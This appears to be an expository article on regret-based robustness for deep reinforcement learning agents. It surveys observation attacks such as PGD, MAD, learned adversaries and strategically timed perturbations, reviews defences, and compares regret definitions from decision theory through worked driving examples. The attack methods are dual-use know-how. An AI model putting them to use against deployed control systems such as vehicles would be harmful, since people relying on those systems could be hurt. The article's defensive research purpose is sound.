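# Regret-based robustness in reinforcement learning: limiting losses under attack and the cost in normal conditions

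## Observation attacks and the standard defences

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, and these agents play video games, control simulated robots and steer simulated cars. A small change to what they observe, often too small for a person to notice, can make them act disastrously. Regret-based robustness is a family of training methods that address this weakness by limiting the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward it would have received in some comparison case. The argument for these methods starts from the faults of three older kinds of defence.

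### The observation adversary

When a car drives on a motorway, the state consists of the positions and speeds of the car and the vehicles around it. The car's actions are to change lane, speed up or slow down, and it earns reward for making progress without a collision. Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

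A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest value.

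An observation adversary alters what the car sees and nothing else. It can shift a distance reading, but the other vehicles stay where they are and the brakes work as before. The limit on its power is a radius $\epsilon$. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write $s_t$ for the true state at step $t$, $z_t$ for the observation, and define the neighbourhood of a state as

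$$N(s_t) = \{z_t : \|z_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which means that no single component of the observation may move by more than $\epsilon$. An adversary is then a function $\mu$ that replaces each state $s$ with some $\mu(s)$ in $N(s)$. The relation runs both ways: if the car observes $z$, the true state must lie somewhere in $N(z)$. Their example is a speed-limit sign. An agent may have no way to detect that the sign shows the wrong limit, so that change belongs in the neighbourhood, whereas a speed-limit sign turned into a stop sign would be easy to catch and falls outside it.

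The nominal value and the attacked value of the same policy are

$$V^{\pi}(z_t) = R(z_t, \pi(z_t)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(z_{t+1})\big], \qquad z_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid z_t, \pi(z_t))$$

$$V^{\pi,\mu}(z_t) = R(s_t, \pi(z_t)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi,\mu}(z_{t+1})\big], \qquad z_{t+1} = \mu(s_{t+1}),\; s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \pi(z_t)).$$

In both lines, the car takes the action its policy picks for $z_t$. In the first line, the observation is true. In the second, the reward and next state come from the real state $s_t$, and the adversary also distorts the next observation. Suppose the car observes a gap of 30 metres and pulls out. The first line gives the value of pulling into a 30-metre gap, and the second gives the value of pulling into the actual gap. Belaire and colleagues define regret as the first value minus the second.

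Their second line works only if $s_t$ can be recovered from $z_t$, so the adversary must never map two states to the same observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the set-up as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), avoids this condition by indexing the attacked value by the true state. It proves that a fixed policy's value under the worst attack satisfies a recursive equation, with a minimum over the neighbourhood at each step, and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to this value. The worst attack on a given policy is therefore well defined. Finding the best policy against its own worst attack is harder. The 2020 paper showed that such a policy may not exist, and *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement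 Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since narrowed this result to a few exceptional states.

Neural networks are known to misread slightly altered images, but they do not account for all of this vulnerability. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid with a goal and some traps, and solved it exactly with a lookup table. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position by a single square repeatedly drove this optimal policy into a trap. Some of the danger therefore comes from the route a policy takes, and a steadier network alone cannot remove it.

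### Attacks and test tasks

The mildest test adds random noise from within the neighbourhood, as a faulty sensor might. Gradient-based attacks use the gradients of the agent's own network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how each component of the observation affects the agent's preference for its current action, moves the observation in the most damaging direction, pulls it back into the neighbourhood if it has left, and repeats, typically ten times or more. On tasks with continuous actions, the attacker can instead follow the gradient of a critic, a learned estimate of $Q$, towards the lowest-valued action.

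Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a critic attack is only as strong as its critic, so a defence can look good merely because the critic is bad. They proposed two alternatives. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the attack. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses no critic. It searches the neighbourhood of $s$ for the observation $\hat s$ that maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$, a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ. The observation that changes the action distribution most need not be the one that reduces the return most.

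All of these attacks pick each perturbation for its effect at that step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call this myopic, since a stronger adversary may accept a small loss now to steer the agent into a trap later. Planning such an attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Zhang and colleagues (2021) treated the agent as part of the environment and trained a second network, the adversary, to output perturbations, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. On simulated robots, the learned adversary made the agent run backwards, whereas earlier attacks could make it stop moving.

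That adversary has to produce a perturbation with as many values as the observation, which becomes impractical when the observation is a screen image. PA-AD, the attack of Sun and colleagues, uses a learned "director" to decide in which direction to push the agent's action probabilities. An "actor", which does no learning, then uses the agent's gradients to compute an observation that pushes them that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's problem is small however many pixels the screen has. However, the attacker must be able to read the victim's network.

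Strategically timed attacks alter the agent's observations only at critical steps. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced them and reported that, on five Atari games, they cut reward as much as attacking at every step while attacking a quarter as often. An attack of this kind on a self-driving car would falsify one reading just as the car decides to change lane.

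A method's measured robustness also depends on how thoroughly the evaluation searches for strong attacks. Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings, so Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each task in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Earlier evaluations had used as few as 30.

Nearly all the tests use one of three suites. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent applies continuous forces to the joints of a body and earns reward for moving forward. The usual bodies are Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with observations of 11, 17, 17 and 111 numbers, and common radii run from 0.05 to 0.15 on normalised observations. The Atari suite (usually Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner) has screen images for observations and a small set of discrete actions, and attacks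 shift each pixel by 1/255 or 3/255 of its range. Belaire and colleagues add highway driving, particularly the task highway-fast-v0, where one bad decision can end in a crash. Two training algorithms recur throughout. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns $Q$ and takes the action with the highest estimate, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps and can handle continuous actions.

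### Training against a learned adversary

The most direct defence is to attack the agent while it learns. In one early attempt, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on observations perturbed by a simple critic attack, but the agents lost most of their performance in normal conditions and gained no reliable protection.

The 2021 paper proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) as a defence. ATLA first freezes the adversary and updates the agent by running it on perturbed observations. It then freezes the agent and updates the adversary by running it against the agent with the sign of the reward reversed. The two phases alternate, so the agent always trains against an adversary fitted to its current policy. When the adversary is frozen, one observation may stem from several true states, and the agent can do better by remembering earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues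 therefore gave some of their agents a network with memory, and these agents tended to be more robust. PA-ATLA, from Sun and colleagues, keeps the alternation but uses PA-AD as the adversary.

This defence requires training a second learner, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimate doubles both the computation and the experience that training requires. Belaire and colleagues object that an agent trained this way is robust only to the behaviour it trained against. They tested a PA-ATLA agent with random perturbations, which are weaker than the attacks it had faced in training, and on Hopper it lost more than half of its nominal return.

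Their radius of 0.15 was twice the one that Zhang and colleagues use for Hopper, so part of that loss may have come from an attack stronger than the agent was trained to withstand. But the same type of agent also lost nearly half its return on HalfCheetah, where 0.15 is the usual radius. Liang and colleagues similarly found that their PA-ATLA walker had learned to hop on one leg, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. However, Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA agents against six kinds of attack, including random noise, and found that the protection carried over. The complaint seems sound as a warning about particular agents but weaker as a general claim about adversarial training.

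### Choosing for the worst case

A maximin objective drops the particular attacker and asks for the policy whose worst-case return is highest, $\max_\pi \min_\mu V^{\pi,\mu}(s_0)$. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea one action at a time. Their method, CARRL, leaves a trained DQN untouched and changes only how it picks actions at run time:

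$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in N(z)} Q(s,a).$$

For each action, the agent estimates the lowest value it could have in any true state consistent with the observation, then takes the action for which this worst-case value is highest. Computing the exact minimum over a neural network is too slow for real-time control, so CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound instead. It passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network and replaces each nonlinear activation function with straight lines above and below it. This technique, called convex relaxation, is used in most of the defences that follow. It also yields a certificate, an upper limit on how much estimated value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the unknown true state.

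Critics of maximin say it is too cautious. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 if the gap is as the car reads it and 1 if the gap is as short as the neighbourhood allows, while hanging back is worth 2 either way. Maximin compares only the lowest value of each action, 1 and 2, so the car hangs back. It loses 8 in the likely case, where the reading is correct, to gain 1 in the unlikely one.

Everett and colleagues observed this behaviour themselves in their collision-avoidance task, where an agent with a large assumed radius ran away from the other vehicle and never reached its goal, even though nobody was disturbing its observations. They attribute this partly to loose lower bounds and partly to the agent entering states it had rarely seen in training. Loose bounds cannot fully explain the problem, because in Pong they computed the minimum exactly, by trying every possible ball position, and reward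 still fell once the assumed radius exceeded the adversary's real one. Across all their tasks, CARRL worked best when the designer's radius roughly matched the attacker's, which the designer seldom knows.

They also propose a variant that is relevant to later regret methods. It subtracts from each action's worst-case value a penalty for the gap between its highest and lowest possible values, so the agent prefers actions whose outcome depends little on which nearby state is the true one. If the penalty's weight is extreme, the agent ignores performance and picks the least sensitive action.

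CARRL has a further limit, which Liang and colleagues spell out. Its $Q$ assumes that no one will attack after the current step, so an action can look safe now and lead into a place where the next attack is ruinous. Their own method, WocaR, carries the attack forward in time. It learns a second critic from the recursion

$$\underline{Q}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} \underline{Q}^\pi(s',a')\Big],$$

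where $A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)$ is the set of actions that an adversary could trick the policy into taking at $s'$. Convex relaxation supplies a slightly enlarged version of that set. The critic learns from experience the agent has already collected, so WocaR has no attacker to train.

Belaire and colleagues count WocaR among the maximin methods, but it fits that label only loosely. Its policy is trained to minimise a weighted sum of three losses: the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, a loss that favours actions with a high $\underline{Q}^\pi$, and a penalty on actions that change between nearby observations. The penalty gives more weight to states with a large gap between the best and worst actions, so a state where a car is about to merge counts for more than one where it is on an empty road. Because the sum includes the ordinary loss, a designer can make WocaR less cautious. The criticism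 of over-caution therefore applies fully to CARRL but only partly to WocaR.

### Keeping actions steady

Regularisation methods try to stop the attack from having any effect on the action. If the car brakes at an observed gap of 20 metres, it should also brake at every reading within $\epsilon$ of 20 metres, and then the adversary gains nothing by moving the reading. The justification comes from Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that the distance between the policy's action probabilities at nearby observations limits the damage:

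$$\max_s \Big\{V^\pi(s) - \min_\mu V^{\pi,\mu}(s)\Big\} \;\le\; \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in N(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Both values in this formula start from the true state $s$. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The factor $\alpha$ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward. The SA-MDP regularisers add a version of the right-hand side to the training loss. For PPO the penalty is a KL divergence, and for DQN it is a term that grows when another action has a higher Q-value than the preferred one anywhere in the neighbourhood.

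The bound is too loose to guarantee much, though it does give a reason to reduce the distance between action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 20,000 times the largest reward, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. A distance of 0.01 is therefore enough to make the bound as large as the maximum possible difference.

RADIAL, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, trains on a mixture,

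$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\kappa$ sets the balance between nominal and robust performance. They build $L_{\text{adv}}$ in two ways. For PPO it is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation: the calculation assigns good actions the lowest probability an attack could give them, and bad actions the highest. For DQN it measures overlap. Convex relaxation gives each action an interval of possible $Q$ values across the neighbourhood, and if the interval of a worse action reaches into that of the chosen one, an attack might swap them. RADIAL penalises that overlap in proportion to how much worse the other action is.

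According to Belaire and colleagues, methods in this family make attacks succeed less often but do not reduce the damage when they do succeed. Liang and colleagues make a similar argument using the example of two routes home that are equally good without interference, one of which passes close to a bomb. A policy that takes this route may barely change its action under attack and still hit the bomb.

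Belaire and colleagues support the charge with a strategically timed attack on highway-fast-v0, where all the methods they compared score about 22 points undisturbed. The attack changed RADIAL's action in only 5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the comparison, yet RADIAL's score fell to about 4. These figures are hard to reconcile. If an episode contained about six attempts, as the reported count suggests, a 5% success rate means about one changed action every three episodes, and the episodes without one should have kept the average well above 4. The example may draw on selected episodes. RADIAL's overlap penalty also does consider how bad the substitute action is, at least by the network's own undisturbed estimate. The two-routes argument is stronger than the highway evidence, because a penalty on changed actions does not by itself lead the car to choose a safer road.

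These defences may also make agents less robust to changes outside the neighbourhood. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) varied the brightness, contrast and rotation of Atari screens and found that ordinary agents could withstand such changes better than agents trained with RADIAL or the SA-MDP regulariser.

### What the regularisers have in common

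SA-MDP regularisation, RADIAL and WocaR came from different starting points, and practitioners found by trial that adding the first to either of the others helped. Andam and colleagues explain why. They write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ for its return under the strongest adversary, and prove for all three methods a bound of the form

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{method}}}{1-\gamma} + c\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}}\big)[s]\Big].$$

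The second term is the SA-MDP penalty, averaged over the states that the policy visits, and only the constant $c$ differs between methods. For SA-MDP regularisation, $L_{\text{method}}$ is zero. For RADIAL, it is a loss that falls when the actions taken under attack remain good by nominal standards. For WocaR, it is a loss that falls when the policy's normal actions remain good by worst-case standards. RADIAL or WocaR on its own therefore reduces only one part of the bound. In the 2026 experiments, adding the SA-MDP penalty raised both methods' return under attack on each of the three MuJoCo tasks.

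The left-hand side is a nominal return minus the worst return under attack, which is the difference Belaire and colleagues aim to minimise. The regularisation methods already targeted this difference through loose upper bounds, so the contrast between regularisation and regret is less sharp than the 2024 paper presents it.

Designers usually choose the weight that these methods put on robustness by trying several values, then hold it fixed. Andam and colleagues interpret this as maximising nominal return subject to a floor on worst-case return, with the penalty weight for breaking the constraint (its Lagrange multiplier) fixed in advance. They instead adjust the multiplier during training, raising it while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it once the policy complies. In two of their three algorithms, the constraint is a cap on the gap between nominal and worst-case return,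 which the designer sets as a share of nominal return. They tried caps of 10%, 20% and 50%, and 20% gave the most consistent results.

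## What regret is measured against

Belaire and colleagues use "regret" for the gap that Andam and colleagues cap. The word has an older meaning in decision theory and other meanings in machine learning. Every definition subtracts the return of the policy being studied from some other return, but the source of that other return varies. The choice of definition can therefore change which policy is selected from the same list.

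Suppose a designer is choosing among four driving policies and has one known attack to consider. Fast overtakes whenever the gap looks long enough, Careful overtakes only with room to spare, Slow stays behind the traffic, and Idle pulls over and barely moves.

| Policy | Return without attack | Return with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 |
| Careful | 85 | 70 |
| Slow | 72 | 72 |
| Idle | 10 | 10 |

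A real adversary would tailor its attack to each policy, but this example uses a single fixed attack. That leaves only two scenarios, so every definition below reduces to a subtraction. Ordinary training uses only the first column and selects Fast. Maximin compares the lower of each policy's two returns (20, 70, 72 and 10) and selects Slow. Slow's return is 13 points lower than Careful's in normal conditions and 2 points higher under attack.

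### Savage's criterion

Best-policy regret compares a policy with whichever policy would have done best in the same scenario:

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi',\mu}(s_0) - V^{\pi,\mu}(s_0).$$

Here $\mu$ is either an attack or the harmless adversary that leaves every observation unchanged. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the policy is the best available in that scenario. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all scenarios.

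In the example, the best return is 100 without the attack and 72 with it. Fast has regrets of 0 and 52 respectively, Careful 15 and 2, Slow 28 and 0, and Idle 90 and 62. The largest regrets are therefore 52, 15, 28 and 90. The criterion picks Careful because its largest regret is the smallest of the four, whereas neither ordinary training nor maximin picked it.

The criterion comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, traces it to an article of 1951, and Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, gives the full account. Savage wrote $I(f;i)$ for the expected income from an act $f$ when the world is in state $i$, and defined

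$$L(f;i) = \max_{f'} I(f';i) - I(f;i).$$

He called this quantity "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional a word and might suggest that people always find out what they missed. Bonanno shows that whether they find out matters if regret means a feeling. In one of his examples, the ordinary rule picks one act, but a person who will learn only their own payoff, and can regret only what they know they missed, picks another. For a designer comparing policies, regret is a calculation, and the agent need never discover that it was attacked.

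Savage was revising the work of Abraham Wald, who had proposed maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the smallest worst-case loss, where loss meant negative income. Savage at first took Wald to mean minimax regret, because the two rules agree when the best possible income is zero in every state, as it is in the problems Wald treated as typical. The economist Charles Manski notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) that they agree more generally whenever the best achievable result is the same in every state. They disagree among the four driving policies because the attack lowers the best achievable return from 100 to 72.

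Savage objected that maximin can make evidence worthless. Suppose a man needs a ladder and his old one may be defective. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit of income if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A new ladder costs him 1 either way. He can also run a free test that is right 95% of the time. If he follows the test, his expected income is −1.45 when the old ladder is defective and 0.9 when it is sound. Under maximin, he compares −1.45 with the certain −1 from buying a new ladder, so he ignores the test and throws the old one away. Under minimax regret, he follows the test because his largest regret is then 0.45, compared with 2 if he throws away a sound ladder.

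Economists still give this reason for preferring regret. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, consider someone who starts from even odds on a yes-or-no question and receives one signal, without knowing whether it is perfectly reliable, no better than a coin flip, or something in between. Under maximin, the person assumes the signal is a coin flip and stays at 50%. Regret is the squared distance between the person's belief and the belief they would hold if they knew the signal's quality. A person who minimises the largest regret moves to 75%, but still learns more slowly than someone who knows the quality. When the signals are informative, the regret minimiser's error shrinks with the number of signals $n$ roughly as $e^{-C\sqrt{n}}$, for some constant $C$, rather than exponentially in $n$.

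Minimax regret can also lead a planner to ignore the data. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski gives a medical example in which patients differ along a continuous scale and the planner assumes nothing about how one patient's results bear on another.

The main positive argument for the criterion is that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every scenario. The Careful policy, for example, is never more than 15 points below the best. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recommends the criterion for decision-makers who cannot put credible probabilities on the scenarios.

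When credible probabilities are available, ignoring them can greatly reduce average reward. If the attack occurs on one trip in a thousand, Fast earns 99.92 on average and Careful 84.985, but minimax regret still picks Careful. Savage made the same point with an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Betting and refusing each have a maximum regret of one stake, so the rule recommends tossing a coin to choose between them, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence.

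Savage's rule also allows random mixtures, as in the coin toss. If the car chooses Fast with probability 0.2 and Careful with probability 0.8 at the start of each trip, its expected return is 88 without the attack and 60 with it. Its regret is then 12 in both scenarios, which is better than the 15 for Careful alone. The comparisons below exclude mixtures unless stated otherwise, because Belaire and colleagues' definitions are for policies that do not randomise.

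### A policy compared with itself

Belaire and colleagues begin from the nominal and attacked values set out earlier. Their Definition 1 gives "the regret at each observed state" $z_t$, for a policy $\pi$ and an adversary $\mu$, as

$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z_t) = V^{\pi}(z_t) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z_t).$$

Definition 2 says that the robust policy is the one that "minimizes the maximum regret at the initial observed state" over all adversaries:

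$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_\pi \max_\mu \delta^{\pi,\mu}(z_0).$$

The second formula uses same-policy regret, which measures how far an attack lowers a policy's performance below what that policy achieves undisturbed. The formula looks like Savage's rule, but its regret is different because both terms of Definition 1 use the same $\pi$, with no maximum over other policies.

Under this definition, regret is 80 for Fast, 15 for Careful, and 0 for Slow and Idle. (Careful's regret is 15 under both definitions by coincidence, because it scores 15 points less than Fast without the attack, and the attack lowers its own score by 15 points.) Slow and Idle tie for first place, although Slow scores 62 points more than Idle in both scenarios.

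The tie can arise with other numbers too. If a policy ignores its observations, for example by always braking, the adversary can change what the car sees but not what it does. The nominal and attacked values are then equal if the first observation is true, so the regret is zero. No policy can have a maximum regret below zero, because the harmless adversary always gives a regret of zero. Definition 2 on its own therefore ranks a policy that always brakes at least as high as any useful driving policy.

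Belaire and colleagues introduce regret as a "well-studied robustness objective", but the version with a long history in decision theory is Savage's. Its main attraction is that low regret means near-optimal performance. Low same-policy regret does not guarantee this, since Idle has zero same-policy regret but its return in normal conditions is 90 points below the best.

Same-policy regret is easier to compute than best-policy regret. Computing best-policy regret requires the best return achievable against each adversary, and finding that return is a separate reinforcement learning problem. Same-policy regret requires only two values of the policy that the designer is already training.

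### Adding value back

Belaire and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that minimising regret can lower nominal performance, and for one of their algorithms they add a value term: the agent maximises its value minus a caution weight $\beta$ times its regret. With exact same-policy regret, this objective simplifies to

$$V^\pi - \beta\,\big(V^\pi - V^{\pi,\mu}\big) = (1-\beta)\,V^\pi + \beta\,V^{\pi,\mu}.$$

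It is a weighted average of nominal and attacked value. The same algebra holds when $\mu$ is the worst adversary for $\pi$, because $\pi$'s regret is largest when its attacked value is lowest.

Fast scores $100 - 80\beta$, Careful $85 - 15\beta$, Slow 72 and Idle 10. Idle now always scores below Slow, so the tie is gone. Fast is best when $\beta$ is below 15/65, or about 0.23. Careful is best from there up to 13/15, or about 0.87, and Slow is best above that. At $\beta = 1$ only the attacked value remains, so the objective is exactly maximin.

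For a fixed attack and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the objective also equals the expected return when the attack occurs with probability $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, Fast scores 60, Careful 77.5 and Slow 72, which are the averages of their returns with and without the attack. A designer could therefore get the same trade-offs from a weighted sum of nominal and attacked returns, without a regret term. RADIAL's mixture of an ordinary and an adversarial loss has the same form.

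When $\beta$ exceeds 1, the weight on nominal value turns negative, so the objective penalizes a policy for doing well in normal conditions. Suppose a policy returns 100 without the attack and 80 with it. It beats Slow in both scenarios, but with $\beta = 2$ it scores $-100 + 160 = 60$, while Slow scores 72. As $\beta$ grows further, the regret term dominates the objective, and the difference between Slow and Idle becomes negligible by comparison.

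These results are derived for exact regret and do not carry over to its approximations. Belaire and colleagues train with CCER, a sum of step-by-step differences in reward, in place of exact regret. Value minus CCER is not in general the attacked value, so with CCER $\beta = 1$ need not give maximin, and a weight above 1 need not have the same effect as it does with exact regret.

A designer can also supply the missing value term by maximising nominal return subject to a cap on same-policy regret, as Andam and colleagues do. A cap of 20% of nominal return rules out Fast, which loses 80% of its return to the attack. It would select Careful, which loses about 18% and has the highest nominal return of the remaining policies. A cap of 10% would select Slow. Neither cap would select Idle, because the designer is now maximising return rather than minimising regret.

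### A fixed reference and a moving learner

Reference regret replaces the best policy with one chosen in advance. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use it to train a driving planner against vehicles that behave aggressively. They keep a frozen copy of the original planner and define regret, for a given traffic scene and attack, as

$$\Delta(\pi) = U(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \text{attack}) - U(\pi, \text{attack}),$$

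where $U$ is a return that combines progress and safety. Both planners face the same attack. Unlike best-policy regret, the result can be negative, which means that training has improved on the reference.

With Fast as the reference, the regrets under attack are −50 for Careful, −52 for Slow and 10 for Idle. Slow has the lowest regret because it has the highest attacked return. For a fixed attack, the reference's return is constant, so measuring against it cannot change which policy is best. Nie and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training, showing that in each attack scenario the gradient of the regret points the planner in the same direction as maximising its attacked return.

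The reference starts to matter when the designer gives extra weight to the worst cases, because it helps distinguish poor driving from difficult scenes. Suppose the reference earns 90 in an easy scene and 20 in a hard one, and the planner in training earns 70 and 20. If the worst case is the one with the lowest raw return, the extra weight goes to the hard scene, where the planner already matches the reference. Reference regret shifts that weight to the easy scene, where the planner earns 20 points less than the reference shows to be attainable.

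Reference regret cannot simply replace best-policy regret in Savage's rule, though. The reference policy has zero regret against itself in every scenario, so another policy can have a lower maximum only by beating it in every scenario. If the designer also counted the scenario without an attack, Careful would have a maximum reference regret of 15 and Fast would have 0, so the designer would choose Fast. Nie and colleagues avoid this by calculating regret only under attack and protecting normal driving with separate penalties.

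Online learning, the study of agents that improve while they are being scored, has another quantity called regret. In its simplest form it adds up the shortfall over $K$ episodes of learning,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V^{*}(s_0) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner uses in episode $k$. Other forms let the rewards change from round to round and compare the learner with the best single choice in hindsight. In all of them, regret is the price of not knowing at the start what the learner knows later. A driver who spends three undisturbed trips on Idle, two on Slow and every later trip on Fast accumulates $3 \times 90 + 2 \times 28 = 326$ points of regret and then adds no more. By this measure the learner has succeeded, yet it has settled on the policy that loses most when attacked. The "cumulative" in CCER refers to something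 else, a sum over the steps of a single run.

### The objection from irrelevant options

Best-policy regret depends on the list of policies, or menu, that the designer chooses from. Suppose someone adds a fifth policy, Reckless, which returns 150 without the attack and 0 with it. The best return without the attack rises from 100 to 150, so every other policy's regret in that scenario rises by 50 points.

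| Policy | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 52 | 52 |
| Careful | 15 | 65 |
| Slow | 28 | 78 |
| Idle | 90 | 140 |
| Reckless | – | 72 |

The choice moves from Careful to Fast, even though nobody chooses Reckless and the returns of Fast and Careful have not changed. If random mixtures were allowed, the best mixture in this example would include Reckless, but Savage shows that in other cases the choice can still switch between old options.

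The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He held that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage agreed that the behaviour would be absurd in a rule that claimed to identify the best act, comparing it to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. But he defended the rule only as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what "best" means because they have no firm probabilities, and he thought it most acceptable when the largest possible regret is small. By the 1972 edition he had lost faith even in this, and in the new preface he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

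Manski replies more boldly that obeying the principle is no virtue in itself, and that breaking it matters only if doing so lowers welfare. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that such principles cannot settle the matter without regard to the context of the decision. When minimax regret has a single solution, no other option is at least as good as that solution in every scenario and better in some. Fast passes Manski's test because no other policy on the longer menu matches or beats it in both scenarios.

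The reply shows that the new choice is defensible, but it gives no reason to change the old one. By switching from Careful to Fast, the designer gains 15 points without the attack and loses 50 under attack, because of a policy that will never drive the car. A defender can answer that Reckless showed that 150 was attainable. That answer has some force if the designer wants to stay close to whatever is achievable, but very little if the aim is to limit the damage from attacks.

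The menu is even harder to define when decisions unfold over time. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether options already passed up should still count. A car that has driven past its exit can no longer take it, but regret for the rest of the trip might still be measured against the return from taking it. If forgone options stay on the menu, Halpern and Leung can characterise when a form of consistency between earlier and later choices is guaranteed.

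Chernoff's objection doesn't apply to same-policy regret, which is calculated only from a policy's own two returns. Adding Reckless leaves the other four policies' scores unchanged. At a caution weight of 0.5, Reckless scores 75, so Careful still has the highest score, at 77.5.

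## Which variance a regret penalty reduces

Belaire and colleagues explain intuitively that a policy trained to minimise same-policy regret works by "avoiding actions that have high variance across neighboring states". Variance normally means the average squared distance of a random quantity from its mean. A neighbourhood is only a set of possible states, so variance across it is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to those states. The claim could refer to three different quantities, and a regret penalty does not affect them equally.

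"Variance" can refer to three things here. The first is the spread of reward across a neighbourhood of states. If a car observes a gap of 30 metres, pulling out might earn 1 if the gap is 30 metres and −10 if it is 25 metres. The second is same-policy regret, the difference between a policy's mean return without an attack and its mean return with one. The third is ordinary variance of return, which comes from chance. With the same policy, another driver may brake suddenly on one undisturbed trip and not on another.

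Exact same-policy regret is a difference between two averages, so it contains no information about how widely returns vary around either one. The same is true of the gap that Andam and colleagues bound, and of the adversarial counterfactual error that later replaced regret in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024).

### What an attack adds to the variance

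Let $G$ be the return of one trip and let $C$ record whether the adversary is active on it. The law of total variance splits the variance of $G$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid C]\big).$$

The first part is the average variance within each condition, and the second is the variance between the two conditions' means. Suppose the adversary is active on a fraction $p$ of trips and the policy's regret is $d$. The overall mean then lies $pd$ below the undisturbed mean and $(1-p)d$ above the attacked mean, so the between-condition part is

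$$(1-p)(pd)^2 + p\big((1-p)d\big)^2 = p(1-p)d^2.$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 576 for the Fast policy of the earlier example, whose regret is 80, and about 20 for Careful, whose regret is 15. Lower regret therefore reduces one part of the variance, and the effect is large because regret is squared.

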